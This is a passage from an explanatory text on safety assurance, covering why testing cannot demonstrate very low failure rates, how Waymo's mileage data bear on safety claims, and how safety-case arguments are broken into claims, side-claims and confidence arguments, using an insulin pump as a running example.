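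This mistake is easy to make with software, because a program that starts from the same state and receives the same input normally gives the same answer. Running one test case 299 times therefore normally provides no more evidence than running it once. Failures in service look random only because inputs from the outside world vary, so testers have to draw their cases at random from the inputs the system will meet.

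The mix of test cases must also match the mix in real use. Suppose a fifth of blockages happen at low dose rates, where the alarm misses 10% of them, and it never misses at higher rates. The overall miss rate is 2%, but engineers who test only at high rates will never see a miss, however many trials they run. Testing at low rates would expose the fault, but the miss rate in those trials would be higher than in home use, so the engineers would have to weight the results by how often patients use each dose.

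The failure rate also has to stay constant. Running 36,000 memory boards for a month gives 3,000 board-years, but all of them come from the first month of each board's life, so they provide no evidence about wear. Every failure also has to be detected. If the test equipment misses half of them, a system failing at twice the permitted rate appears to be failing at exactly the permitted rate.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

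Regulators have often translated "extremely unlikely" into numbers like 10⁻⁹. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli asked whether anyone could show by experiment that software meets them. In their example, a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average. Budgets for fault-tolerant flight systems seldom allow more than ten copies.

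Butler and Finelli then examined two proposed shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then predicts the rate after the latest repair. They applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the failure rate kept following the curve exactly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

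The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability could be between zero and about 10⁻² per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One likely reason is that programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

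No feasible test can establish that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so that independent versions would fail together roughly 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If they actually fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers could sincerely report that the system is several hundred times more reliable than it is.

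Bev Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In Strigini's summary, operational testing alone cannot give confidence in safety over a much longer future. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing even to their 10⁻⁹ target takes only about 16 months. More modest claims can still be useful. For a shutdown system that acts once a year, 2,995 simulated demands are enough to support a limit of one failure per 1,000 demands, provided the simulation is realistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers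 can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that where they can, a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Adding what people knew before the test

The zero-failure test treats a carefully verified alarm the same as one of unknown quality. Bayesian inference accounts for the difference by starting with a prior distribution, which records how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, and updating it with the results. But engineers rarely have grounds for a whole distribution. If they pick a convenient curve, as Strigini complains, they are pretending to know more than they do, and the answer can be seriously optimistic.

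With conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the prior beliefs they can justify, such as "we are 90% confident that this alarm can't miss a complete blockage", rather than a full prior distribution. They then calculate the worst prior distribution compatible with that statement.

For the alarm, the worst case is easy to see. The remaining 10% of doubt does most damage if it all sits on a miss rate of 1%, which is just high enough to make the claim false and so the hardest to detect. Write q for the prior confidence. After n trials without a miss, the probability that the claim is true is at least

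q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

| Prior confidence that the alarm can't miss | Trials without a miss for a 95% probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 75 |
| 50% | 293 |
| 10% | 512 |

Good prior evidence therefore cuts the number of trials to a quarter of the usual 299, while weak prior evidence raises it above 299. Strigini reports the same pattern for automated cars. The last row needs extra trials because its conclusion is stronger. It gives the engineers a probability that the claim is true, which the ordinary test doesn't provide.

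In this example, a single miss refutes the statement that the alarm can't miss. The engineers then lose their whole head start, and the 90% begins to look like a mistake.

Prior evidence also can't make extreme claims practical to confirm by testing. Even with 90% prior confidence, confirming a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes about 750 million failure-free hours, or 85,000 years. The 90% also needs justification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, need a figure of about 0.9 for their main results, but admit that generic methods of calculating confidence from an assurance case may struggle to reach it. They expect people to make the final judgement by considering the case as a whole. A sceptic can fairly object that the calculation then rests on an opinion.

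The method is more helpful if the question changes from "how low is the failure rate?" to "will it fail in the next period?" Bloomfield and Rushby give the probability of surviving n demands as

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

where q is the confidence that the system has no critical fault, and f is its chance of failing on each demand if it has one. However large n becomes, the result never falls below q. Experience raises it further. With 90% prior confidence and a period of operation without failure, even the worst case leaves at least a 97% probability of getting through the same amount of operation again, and 93% for nine times as much. With 10% prior confidence the figures are only 48% and 16%.

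Bloomfield and Rushby use this to explain how aircraft certification can work when nobody can show 10⁻⁹ directly. An aircraft type may make more than 100 million flights after perhaps 1,000 test flights. The tests can't justify confidence in all those flights, but they might justify confidence in the first six months of a small fleet. If that period passes without a critical failure, it supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

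Strigini calls this bootstrapping and points out that it resembles what regulators already do. Its drawback is that gathering the evidence puts the first passengers at risk. It also depends on a well-founded prior. Bloomfield and Rushby think the Boeing 737 MAX crashes don't count against their method, because Boeing wasn't following established safety requirements. That is reasonable, but anyone who had assigned the aircraft 90% confidence would have been assuming that Boeing was following them.

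### How many miles for an automated car?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

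These are minimum figures, since real cars will have crashes. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, the fleet would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion. They concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale.

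Ten years later, by the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the most famous of these results. It reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

The resemblance to 275 million is a coincidence and doesn't settle the claim about deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated their figure by assuming no deaths and using a national average that includes freeways, motorcycles and lorries, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

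### What Waymo's mileage can settle

The evidence for the claim "Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than the human drivers around them" can no longer be explained by luck. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's rates work out to about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 predicted by the human benchmark. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures are about three and 58. By the rule for three failures, the true rate of these serious crashes is below 7.8 per 271 million miles at 95% confidence, or about a seventh of the human rate.

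The comparison could still be unfair, because Waymo has to report even tiny collisions, while people often don't report theirs. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. This correction is uncertain, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. They read reports of crashes involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles of Waymo's driverless operation between 2021 and 2024. That rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries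 was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Their judgements were subjective, and the mileage came from Waymo because no law requires companies to publish it.

Teoh and colleagues also found a bias in Waymo's favour. Nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated are also down by 82%. This is good evidence against the claim that empty seats explain most of the difference, though they probably explain some of it.

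The choice of benchmark matters more in some cities than in others. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the study's results by city, and in San Francisco Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human benchmark. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, but they also use different benchmarks. The researchers compared Waymo with drivers across a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it depends on a model of how risk varies within a city.

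Several other claims remain open:

- **Deaths.** Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result and doesn't report fatal crashes separately. The human figures from Teoh and colleagues imply about six fatal crash involvements over 271 million miles. (They count each vehicle, so a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.) With only six expected, one fatal crash would still be significant evidence of a lower rate, but two would not.
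- **The current software.** Waymo pools every release since it began driverless service. If a new release were as good as the pooled record, about 3 million miles would normally be enough to show that its injury rate is below the human one, and Waymo drives millions of miles a week. For serious injuries it would need at least 14 million miles without a single case. An update could easily replace the release before then.
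- **Rare events that affect the whole fleet.** Waymo's confidence intervals treat crashes as independent. Koopman and Widen point out that a power cut that darkens traffic signals, or an overloaded phone network, could affect hundreds of identical cars at once.
- **Better than a sober, attentive driver.** The benchmark includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive driver in simulations, but nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate to compare with.

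Koopman and Widen worry that newer cars might explain an improvement. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing its cars with recent models driven by people. Claims for bodily injury were 90% lower in that comparison and 92% lower in the comparison with all cars, so newer equipment accounts for little of the improvement.

None of these comparisons establishes that the cars are safe enough. Waymo says this too, and leaves that question to its safety case, which it completes before releasing new software. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than human drivers "does not mean" a deployment is safe.

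### When the claim is out of reach

When a claim needs more evidence than anyone can collect, its author can weaken it, narrow its conditions, make it comparative, or argue for it from design and analysis. Each option has a drawback, and many safety cases combine several.

Weakening the limit reduces testing the most. Raising it from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour cuts the evidence needed from 340,000 years to about three and a half, which ten test rigs could collect in a few months. But the new claim permits 100,000 times as many failures, and any broader claim that relied on the old one needs other support. Butler and Finelli saw giving up on experimental proof as almost the only alternative to weakening the limit, and liked neither option. An author can also reduce testing by accepting lower confidence. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At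 that level, their 275 million miles would fall to about 64 million, but a fleet with exactly the human death rate would pass half the time.

Another way to weaken a claim is to limit it to the next few months. This is usually better, because the limit on harm can stay the same, but someone has to renew the claim repeatedly and be willing to stop. A bad start could also do serious damage. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that public anger over a crash by an unready car could halt the whole industry.

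Narrowing the conditions in a claim doesn't reduce the number of trials needed, because that number depends on p, and p is the same whether the claim covers one city or fifty. It does make it easier for a test to represent those conditions, but evidence from elsewhere no longer counts directly. Waymo has had no serious injury crashes over its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and they would have had none about 15% of the time by chance. The claim for Atlanta alone therefore lacks strong support, even though the pooled claim for all cities has it. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 4% above the human one, but Collision Repair Mag, a trade magazine, reports that this rested on about 555,000 miles. Only two or three crashes would be expected over that distance.

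If a claim covers only certain conditions, something also has to keep the system within them. For a claim that covers only dry roads, the car needs a reliable way to detect rain and a safe place to stop, and the author needs claims about both.

With a comparative claim, nobody has to agree on an acceptable failure rate, but less testing is needed only if the difference is large. A self-driving fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need 11 billion miles to show it. If its death rate were a fifth of theirs, it would have an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allowed two deaths. Faults in the baseline also weaken the claim, and the baseline can change. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car only slightly safer than the drivers of 1994 would have been much less safe than those of 2013. Claiming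 only that the new system is not much worse than the old one allows a shorter test, but readers then have to accept that "not much worse" is good enough.

Arguing from design and analysis can greatly reduce the testing needed. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) considers a car that has to brake for stationary objects on a straight road. The target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. Testing the whole car would take about 300,000 kilometres without a collision. The paper instead splits the problem in two. If objects appear less than once per 100 kilometres, and the chance that the sensors fail to detect an object in time is below 1 in 1,000, then the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per kilometre.

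Each part needs 97.5% confidence to keep the total at 95%, because the two chances of error add up. The sensors then need about 3,700 successful approaches to objects, which engineers can arrange on a test track. The road needs a separate survey. If the company later changes the sensors, it can keep the survey and repeat only the approaches.

The calculation also avoids the mistake made with the three versions of a program. The sensors have several opportunities to detect each object, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, that a sensor which misses an object at its best opportunity misses it every time. They therefore don't multiply together the probabilities of missing it each time.

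The conclusion holds only if the model is accurate. In this model, the car travels at constant speed, the road surface never changes, the brakes always work and objects don't move. So 3,700 perfect approaches to stationary objects don't show that the car will stop for a dog that runs into the road. Vaicenavicius and colleagues present the model as a teaching example and don't claim that it is realistic. A richer model could include wet roads and worn brakes, but each addition needs its own evidence, and a reviewer still has to ask what the engineers left out.

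## Breaking a claim into smaller claims

Vaicenavicius and colleagues split one claim about collisions into a claim about the road and a claim about the sensors, so that engineers could test each separately. People who write safety cases do the same with claims that involve no arithmetic. Nobody can test "the pump is adequately safe" directly, so they break it into smaller claims that an engineer can test, such as "the pump's alarm sounds".

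Splitting claims repeatedly gives an argument the shape of a tree. If a reviewer rejects a claim, the tree shows which broader claims have lost support. Reviewers have a harder time noticing when sub-claims are true but not enough to establish the claim above them, because they can't point to a false sub-claim.

### Kelly's six steps, applied to the infusion pump

Tim Kelly set out a widely used method for building such a tree in his 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of York. Hawkins applies it to his insulin pump:

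1. State the claim. Here it is the top-level claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
2. Define its terms. Context entries identify the pump and routine use, and define "adequately safe" as having every hazard reduced as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
3. Choose a strategy, which is the line of reasoning from narrower claims to this one. The definition of "adequately safe" makes the choice easy: argue hazard by hazard.
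4. Define the terms in the strategy. It mentions "identified credible hazards", so one context entry defines these as the hazards in the hazard log, and another points to the current log.
5. Carry out the strategy by writing the new claims. The log lists hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar) and infection from using the pump. Hawkins writes one claim for each, and the author returns to step 1 with each of them.
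6. When evidence can support a claim directly, cite the evidence and stop.

Choosing the strategy takes the most judgement. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests asking what would convince the reader that the claim is true. It gives two other common strategies, arguing subsystem by subsystem and restating the claim in more specific terms. For the pump, arguing by subsystem would be risky, because a pump can cause an infection even when every part works correctly.

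Hawkins's example stops after one round, with no evidence under any of the three hazard claims. The branch below continues from the claim about hyperglycaemia. The parts marked "added" are not in his example, and the evidence is invented.

- The risk of hyperglycaemia from the pump is ALARP.
  - Added: the risk of hyperglycaemia from a blocked tube is ALARP.
    - Added: in home use, the pump sounds an alarm within 30 minutes of at least 99% of complete blockages.
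      - Added: in 299 trials on 299 pumps, the alarm sounded within 30 minutes of a complete blockage every time.
        - Added evidence: section 4 of the blockage test report.
    - Added: patients who hear the alarm restore their insulin supply before their blood sugar passes the safe maximum.
    - Added: no further safeguard against blockages is reasonably practicable.
  - Added: a similar claim for an empty reservoir, a flat battery and each other cause of too little insulin.

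The claim about further safeguards is easy to forget, but without it the branch shows only that the pump has a good alarm, not that the risk is ALARP. The claim about patients has no evidence yet and will probably need a trial in people's homes.

The lowest claim describes what happened in the trials, not how the pump behaves in general. This follows the working group's advice to make the claim next to the evidence an unambiguous statement of what the evidence shows, and to cite the relevant section instead of a whole report. A reviewer can then check the claim against section 4, and ask separately whether the trials resemble home use.

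### Five building blocks and the side-claim

In GSN, an author can connect claims in any way that a strategy can explain. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, builds on Adelard's CAE notation but allows only five kinds of step, called building blocks. Bloomfield and Rushby think this restriction makes arguments easier to write, because authors don't face a "bewilderment of choice".

| Block | What the author does | Example | What the side-claim has to establish |
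|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a general claim precise | "Adequately safe" becomes "every hazard is ALARP" | A pump that meets the precise claim also meets the general one |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | "Every hazard is ALARP" becomes one claim for each hazard | The list of hazards is complete |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something else | A claim about home use becomes a claim about 299 trials | The trials represent home use |
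| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | The collision rate follows from how often objects appear and how often the sensors miss them | The formula fits the real car and road |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | The claim about the trials rests on the test report | The report covers the right pumps and every trial |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, count a sixth block, which supports a claim by refuting its negation.

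A side-claim states why the sub-claims are enough. If W is the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ are the sub-claims and C is the claim above them, then the step asserts that

W → ((S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C)

where → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". This is logically equivalent to

(W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C

so the side-claim is simply one more premise. It has its own place in the diagram because reviewers need to ask a different question about it. The sub-claims are about the pump, while the side-claim is about whether they are the right sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, want the sub-claims and side-claim together to guarantee the claim above. If they don't, the author should flag the step as inductive and treat it with special care.

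Explaining a step isn't the same as justifying it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group compares a GSN strategy to the note that a mathematician writes between two lines of working. Its example starts from

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

and the note "divide both sides by y" leads to

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17.

The note explains the step clearly but leaves out the side-claim that y is not zero. The step is correct only under that condition, because if y is zero, every value of x satisfies the first equation but only x = 17/5 satisfies the second.

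Side-claims are especially important where evidence enters the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured", which describes the evidence, from a claim about "something useful", which interprets it. They illustrate the difference with bullet holes in American aircraft that returned from combat in the Second World War. Examiners found 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed a reason to armour the fuselage.

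But all these aircraft had survived. The measured claim should have been that an aircraft could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft with heavy engine damage hadn't come back, and advised putting armour where the returning aircraft had no holes. The original reasoning needed the side-claim that returning aircraft were representative of all aircraft hit, which was false.

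### "All hazards have been identified"

The step from Hawkins's three hazard claims to his top-level claim needs the side-claim that the hazard log contains every credible hazard of routine use. If the author leaves this out, readers see a claim for each of the three hazards, and nothing appears to be missing. Hawkins notes that experience with earlier pumps had revealed a hazard that wasn't in the log, allergic reactions to the pump's materials. All three claims could be true of a pump that gave patients severe allergic reactions. He adds this hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument.

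The word "identified" in the strategy makes this gap harder to notice, because it limits the argument to hazards in the log.

Bloomfield and Rushby require the side-claim to cover hazards in combination as well as individually. For example, an infection tends to raise blood sugar, so an underdose that would be harmless on most days could be dangerous for a patient with an infection. Separate claims about infection and hyperglycaemia could easily leave out this combined hazard.

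Writing the side-claim down lets reviewers see whether it has any support. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting it with evidence that people diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis.

In GSN, it is better to make the completeness of the log a sub-claim than an assumption, because assumptions don't need support. The working group does this in one of its examples, where "All relevant hazards are identified" is a sub-claim alongside "All hazard integrity requirements are met".

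Other lists of reasons have the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, in which a father must decide whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument is that Tim meets the legal requirements, hasn't had an accident, has a reputation for safe driving and has nothing in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are sufficient. If Tim passed his test last week, for instance, his lack of accidents means very little.

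The added branch about blocked tubes also has a gap, because the claim about risk covers every blockage but the claim about the alarm covers only complete ones. An author who suspects such a gap but can't yet fill it can add a sub-claim labelled "possibly missing", one of three ways Bloomfield and Rushby suggest to mark the doubt. The argument then stays visibly unfinished until someone deals with partial blockages.

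### Starting too low and skipping steps

An author who starts from fitted interlocks instead of the risk they should reduce is "jumping ahead" and leaves out the top of the tree. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes a related mistake, the "leap of faith", which leaves out the middle.

In the working group's example, the claim that a factory press is acceptably safe rests directly on the claim that a cage surrounds its drive belts. To repair the argument, the author adds a strategy of arguing over all identified operating hazards and a claim that the press has sufficient protection against hands being trapped in its drive machinery. The claim about the cage then supports the claim about trapped hands, which supports the top-level claim.

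These additions help readers follow the reasoning and also expose gaps in it. Once the strategy refers to all identified hazards, it is obvious that a cage around the belts does not protect anyone from the plunger. Writing the side-claim reveals the same problem, because the original step depends on "a press with a cage around its drive belts is acceptably safe", which no competent engineer would accept.

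Leaps can also occur between a claim and its evidence. In another example from the working group, an author supports "Requirement 6.3 (Defence in Depth) has been met" by citing the plant design. A reader would have to study the whole design to guess which features the author had in mind. If the author adds an intermediate claim that three independent protection systems can shut the plant down, the reader knows what to look for and can refute the claim by finding a fault that disables all three.

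### How doubt accumulates

Breaking a claim up makes each part easier to support, but small doubts about the parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten sub-claims, and assessors have 1% doubt about each. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple upper limit on the doubt in the conclusion, which is the sum of the doubts in the claims that support it:

doubt(C) ≤ doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ)

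Ten sub-claims that each have a 1% chance of being false therefore leave up to 10% doubt in the conclusion. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The chance is 10% if no two can be false together, and 1% if they are always all true or all false. The conclusion could still be true when a sub-claim is false, unless it requires every sub-claim to be true, as Hawkins's definition of "adequately safe" does.

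Doubt about the inference adds to the doubt about the smaller claims. If the assessors also have 5% doubt that the hazard list is complete, the limit rises to 15%, or about 14% if all the doubts are independent.

Real arguments are often much bigger. If an argument depends on 100 independent sub-claims, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 63%. Barrett and colleagues raise this problem for safety cases about advanced AI models, whose arguments are typically large. A reviewer who finds every individual claim convincing may still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

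### The case for and against putting numbers on confidence

Calculations like these can show where more work would help most. In the example with 5% doubt about the hazard list, halving that doubt lowers the limit by 2.5 percentage points, while removing all doubt about two of the ten sub-claims lowers it by only two.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that numbers prevent misunderstandings. They cite the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently and the confusion contributed to a major strategic failure. Numbers also help engineers decide how much evidence they can leave out for a less critical system.

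But Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a case where using numbers did harm. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers were seriously concerned about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on risk calculations that underestimated the uncertainty.

Nešić and colleagues summarise a critique of twelve such techniques from Graydon and Holloway (2016), *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Where possible, Graydon and Holloway built their counterexamples by varying each technique's published example. They reproduced ten of these examples and found implausible results for nine techniques, not ten as Nešić and colleagues imply. Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical assessment.

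One of the twelve rates confidence on a scale from "very low" to "very high" and combines the ratings as a weighted average. In its example, confidence that a computation is correct is the average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof about the software. Suppose that confidence in the proof is very high but confidence in the specification is very low. With equal weights, the average is in the middle of the scale, even though proving that software meets the wrong specification is little reason to trust it. (This illustration is not one of Graydon and Holloway's own counterexamples.)

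Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier formulas either add up the doubts about the sub-claims or multiply the confidence in each one. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that, with either formula, deleting part of an argument raises the calculated confidence in its conclusion. If an author deletes the claim about infection, for example, there is one fewer doubt to count. They reply that the remaining claims then no longer guarantee the conclusion, so the author has to repair the argument before calculating anything. That is fair, but it means the number is meaningless to anyone who hasn't checked the side-claims.

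The formulas also treat all sub-claims alike. Suppose testing would reveal 90% of the faults that worry the assessors, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, would also reveal 90%. Together the two methods would reveal at least 90% of the faults, and 99% if they miss faults independently. Multiplying the two figures gives 81%, which is lower than the figure for either method alone.

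In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either formula for general use, though they keep both for certain steps. Their replacement takes account of why an argument has several sub-claims, for example whether the sub-claims cover different circumstances or approach the same concern in different ways.

They also show that the new method isn't susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is an improvement, but avoiding known errors doesn't establish that the method's results are accurate. Graydon and Holloway say that worked examples can't confirm that a technique is better on average than the alternatives, and that confirming this would take controlled experiments or historical studies.

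*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes recording belief, disbelief and uncertainty for each element of a GSN argument and combining them up to the top-level claim. Practitioners may need some persuading, since only one respondent in the study by Barrett and colleagues had a positive opinion of quantitative methods.

For now, numbers are more useful for comparing parts of an argument than for approving a system. A pass mark depends on absolute values, and Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the absolute values from their earlier method "carry little significance". If a decision needs a probability, such as the chance that a shutdown system fails on demand, they recommend putting it in the claim itself, where evidence about the system can support it.

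### Grading claims true, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose using three grades instead of numbers. An assessor grades a claim true or false only if four conditions hold:

- The evidence points consistently in one direction, and people have actively looked for counter-evidence.
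- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source is trustworthy, or a trusted party has verified it.
- People used recognised methods correctly, or independent experts approved any new ones.

Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless the assessor can safely treat it as an assumption. That requires a reliable way to keep it true, or to detect when it stops being true and respond. If the developer can't control the matter, it must be reasonable to demand that someone else control it.

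The claims are then graded from the bottom of the tree upward. If the side-claim is true, the claim above takes the combined grade of its sub-claims. If the side-claim is false or uncertain, the claim above is uncertain, whatever grades its sub-claims have.

Hafver and colleagues try this on software that looks for cracks in photographs. The top-level claim is that the software detects cracks as well as experts who inspect the structure up close. The evidence is that the software and the experts found cracks equally well in the same test photographs, and for this example that evidence counts as strong. But experts might find more cracks by examining a structure than by looking at photographs of it. Nobody has settled whether they do, so the side-claim that they don't is uncertain. The top-level claim is therefore uncertain too, and more tests on the photographs wouldn't change this.

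They also give a formula that would turn their rule into a probability, and warn against using it:

P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B))

Here A is the argument from the sub-claims, B is the side-claim, and 0.5 stands for complete ignorance. If people are 99% sure of the sub-claims but only 50% sure of the side-claim, the result is about 75%, which sounds fairly reassuring even though the argument's central step may well be wrong.

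One drawback of the three grades is the rule that a false sub-claim makes the claim above it false if the side-claim is true. This is correct only where the sub-claims are necessary as well as sufficient, because a broad claim can still be true when one of its reasons is false. Bloomfield and Rushby are more careful and grade the claim above as unsupported when a sub-claim is false.

The grades also don't show how doubt accumulates across claims. If a conclusion rests on one hundred claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, every claim might be well enough supported to count as true, and the conclusion would then count as true too. Hafver and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on real cases. The method's best feature is that strong evidence in one part of an argument can't compensate for a missing justification in another, so assessors know where more work is needed.

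### Separating risk from confidence

An author can also answer doubts about evidence in words, but if every answer goes in the main argument, readers may lose sight of what keeps patients safe. Hawkins therefore allows a claim into the risk argument only if it has a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. A claim about the blockage alarm belongs there because the patient's blood sugar may rise unnoticed if the alarm stays silent. Claims about its testers' qualifications don't, although those qualifications affect how much readers should trust the test report.

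Those qualifications belong in a confidence argument. A marker in the diagram links this argument to the relevant part of the risk argument. For example, Hawkins links the pump's design document to an argument that the document accurately describes the pump as manufactured. The supporting claims are about the engineers who wrote the document, the reviews it went through and how the company manages its documents.

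He puts claims about use in a third type of argument, the operational argument. In it, three claims support the claim that patients use the pump correctly: someone has defined correct use, users have adequate training, and independent auditors check how they use the pump. The people responsible for operation can then concentrate on the claims that concern them. Some of the evidence, such as audit reports, won't exist until the pump is in use.

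Confidence arguments can become too detailed. In an insulin pump example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, one claim concerns the integrity of the word processor that produced the design document. The working group addresses doubts about the word processor by asking whether there is any counter-evidence and how much an error would matter. Nobody has reported faults in it, and tests of the pump itself should reveal a mistake in the document. That is sensible, but an author who did this for every document would make the risk argument hard to find again. Hawkins's rule is to write a confidence argument only where a specific part of the risk argument needs one.

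Hawkins puts the completeness of the hazard log in a confidence argument, while Bloomfield and Rushby, in Assurance 2.0, make it a side-claim and therefore a premise. Bloomfield and Rushby's choice is better because a missing hazard can make the top-level claim false, whereas a poorly qualified tester only makes it less certain. Records of how the team searched for hazards can still go in a confidence argument that supports the side-claim.

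### When the evidence falls short

Authors often find that the evidence doesn't quite cover the lowest claim in a branch. The working group advises looking for more evidence first. If there isn't any, the author works out what the existing evidence does support, rewords the claim directly above it, and then checks every higher claim that depends on the changed claim.

Suppose the engineers ran all 299 blockage trials at room temperature. The claim about the alarm covers home use, which includes walks in winter. Rewording it affects the whole branch:

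| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | In home use, it sounds within 30 minutes of at least 99% of complete blockages | In home use at room temperature, it does so |
| Blocked tube | The risk of hyperglycaemia is ALARP | The risk is ALARP at room temperature |
| Hyperglycaemia | The risk from the pump is ALARP | The risk is ALARP at room temperature |
| Top-level claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use | The pump is adequately safe for routine use at room temperature |

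If the author changes only the first row, the gap moves up one level, where readers are unlikely to look for it. A claim about room temperature would then support a claim about every temperature. The author can stop revising early if a higher claim has enough other support, for example from a separate flow sensor that engineers have tested in the cold.

The last row also shows what the project would lose by not running the missing tests. A pump that is safe only at room temperature is of little use to someone who works outdoors, so a few weeks of trials in a cold chamber would probably be worth the money.

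The author can also keep the original claim and show what is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to add a new claim above an existing argument. The argument so far supports only the weaker claim about room temperature. The author puts this beside a second claim about the cold, and together they support the original claim about home use. The claim about the cold has no evidence yet, so that branch remains unfinished.

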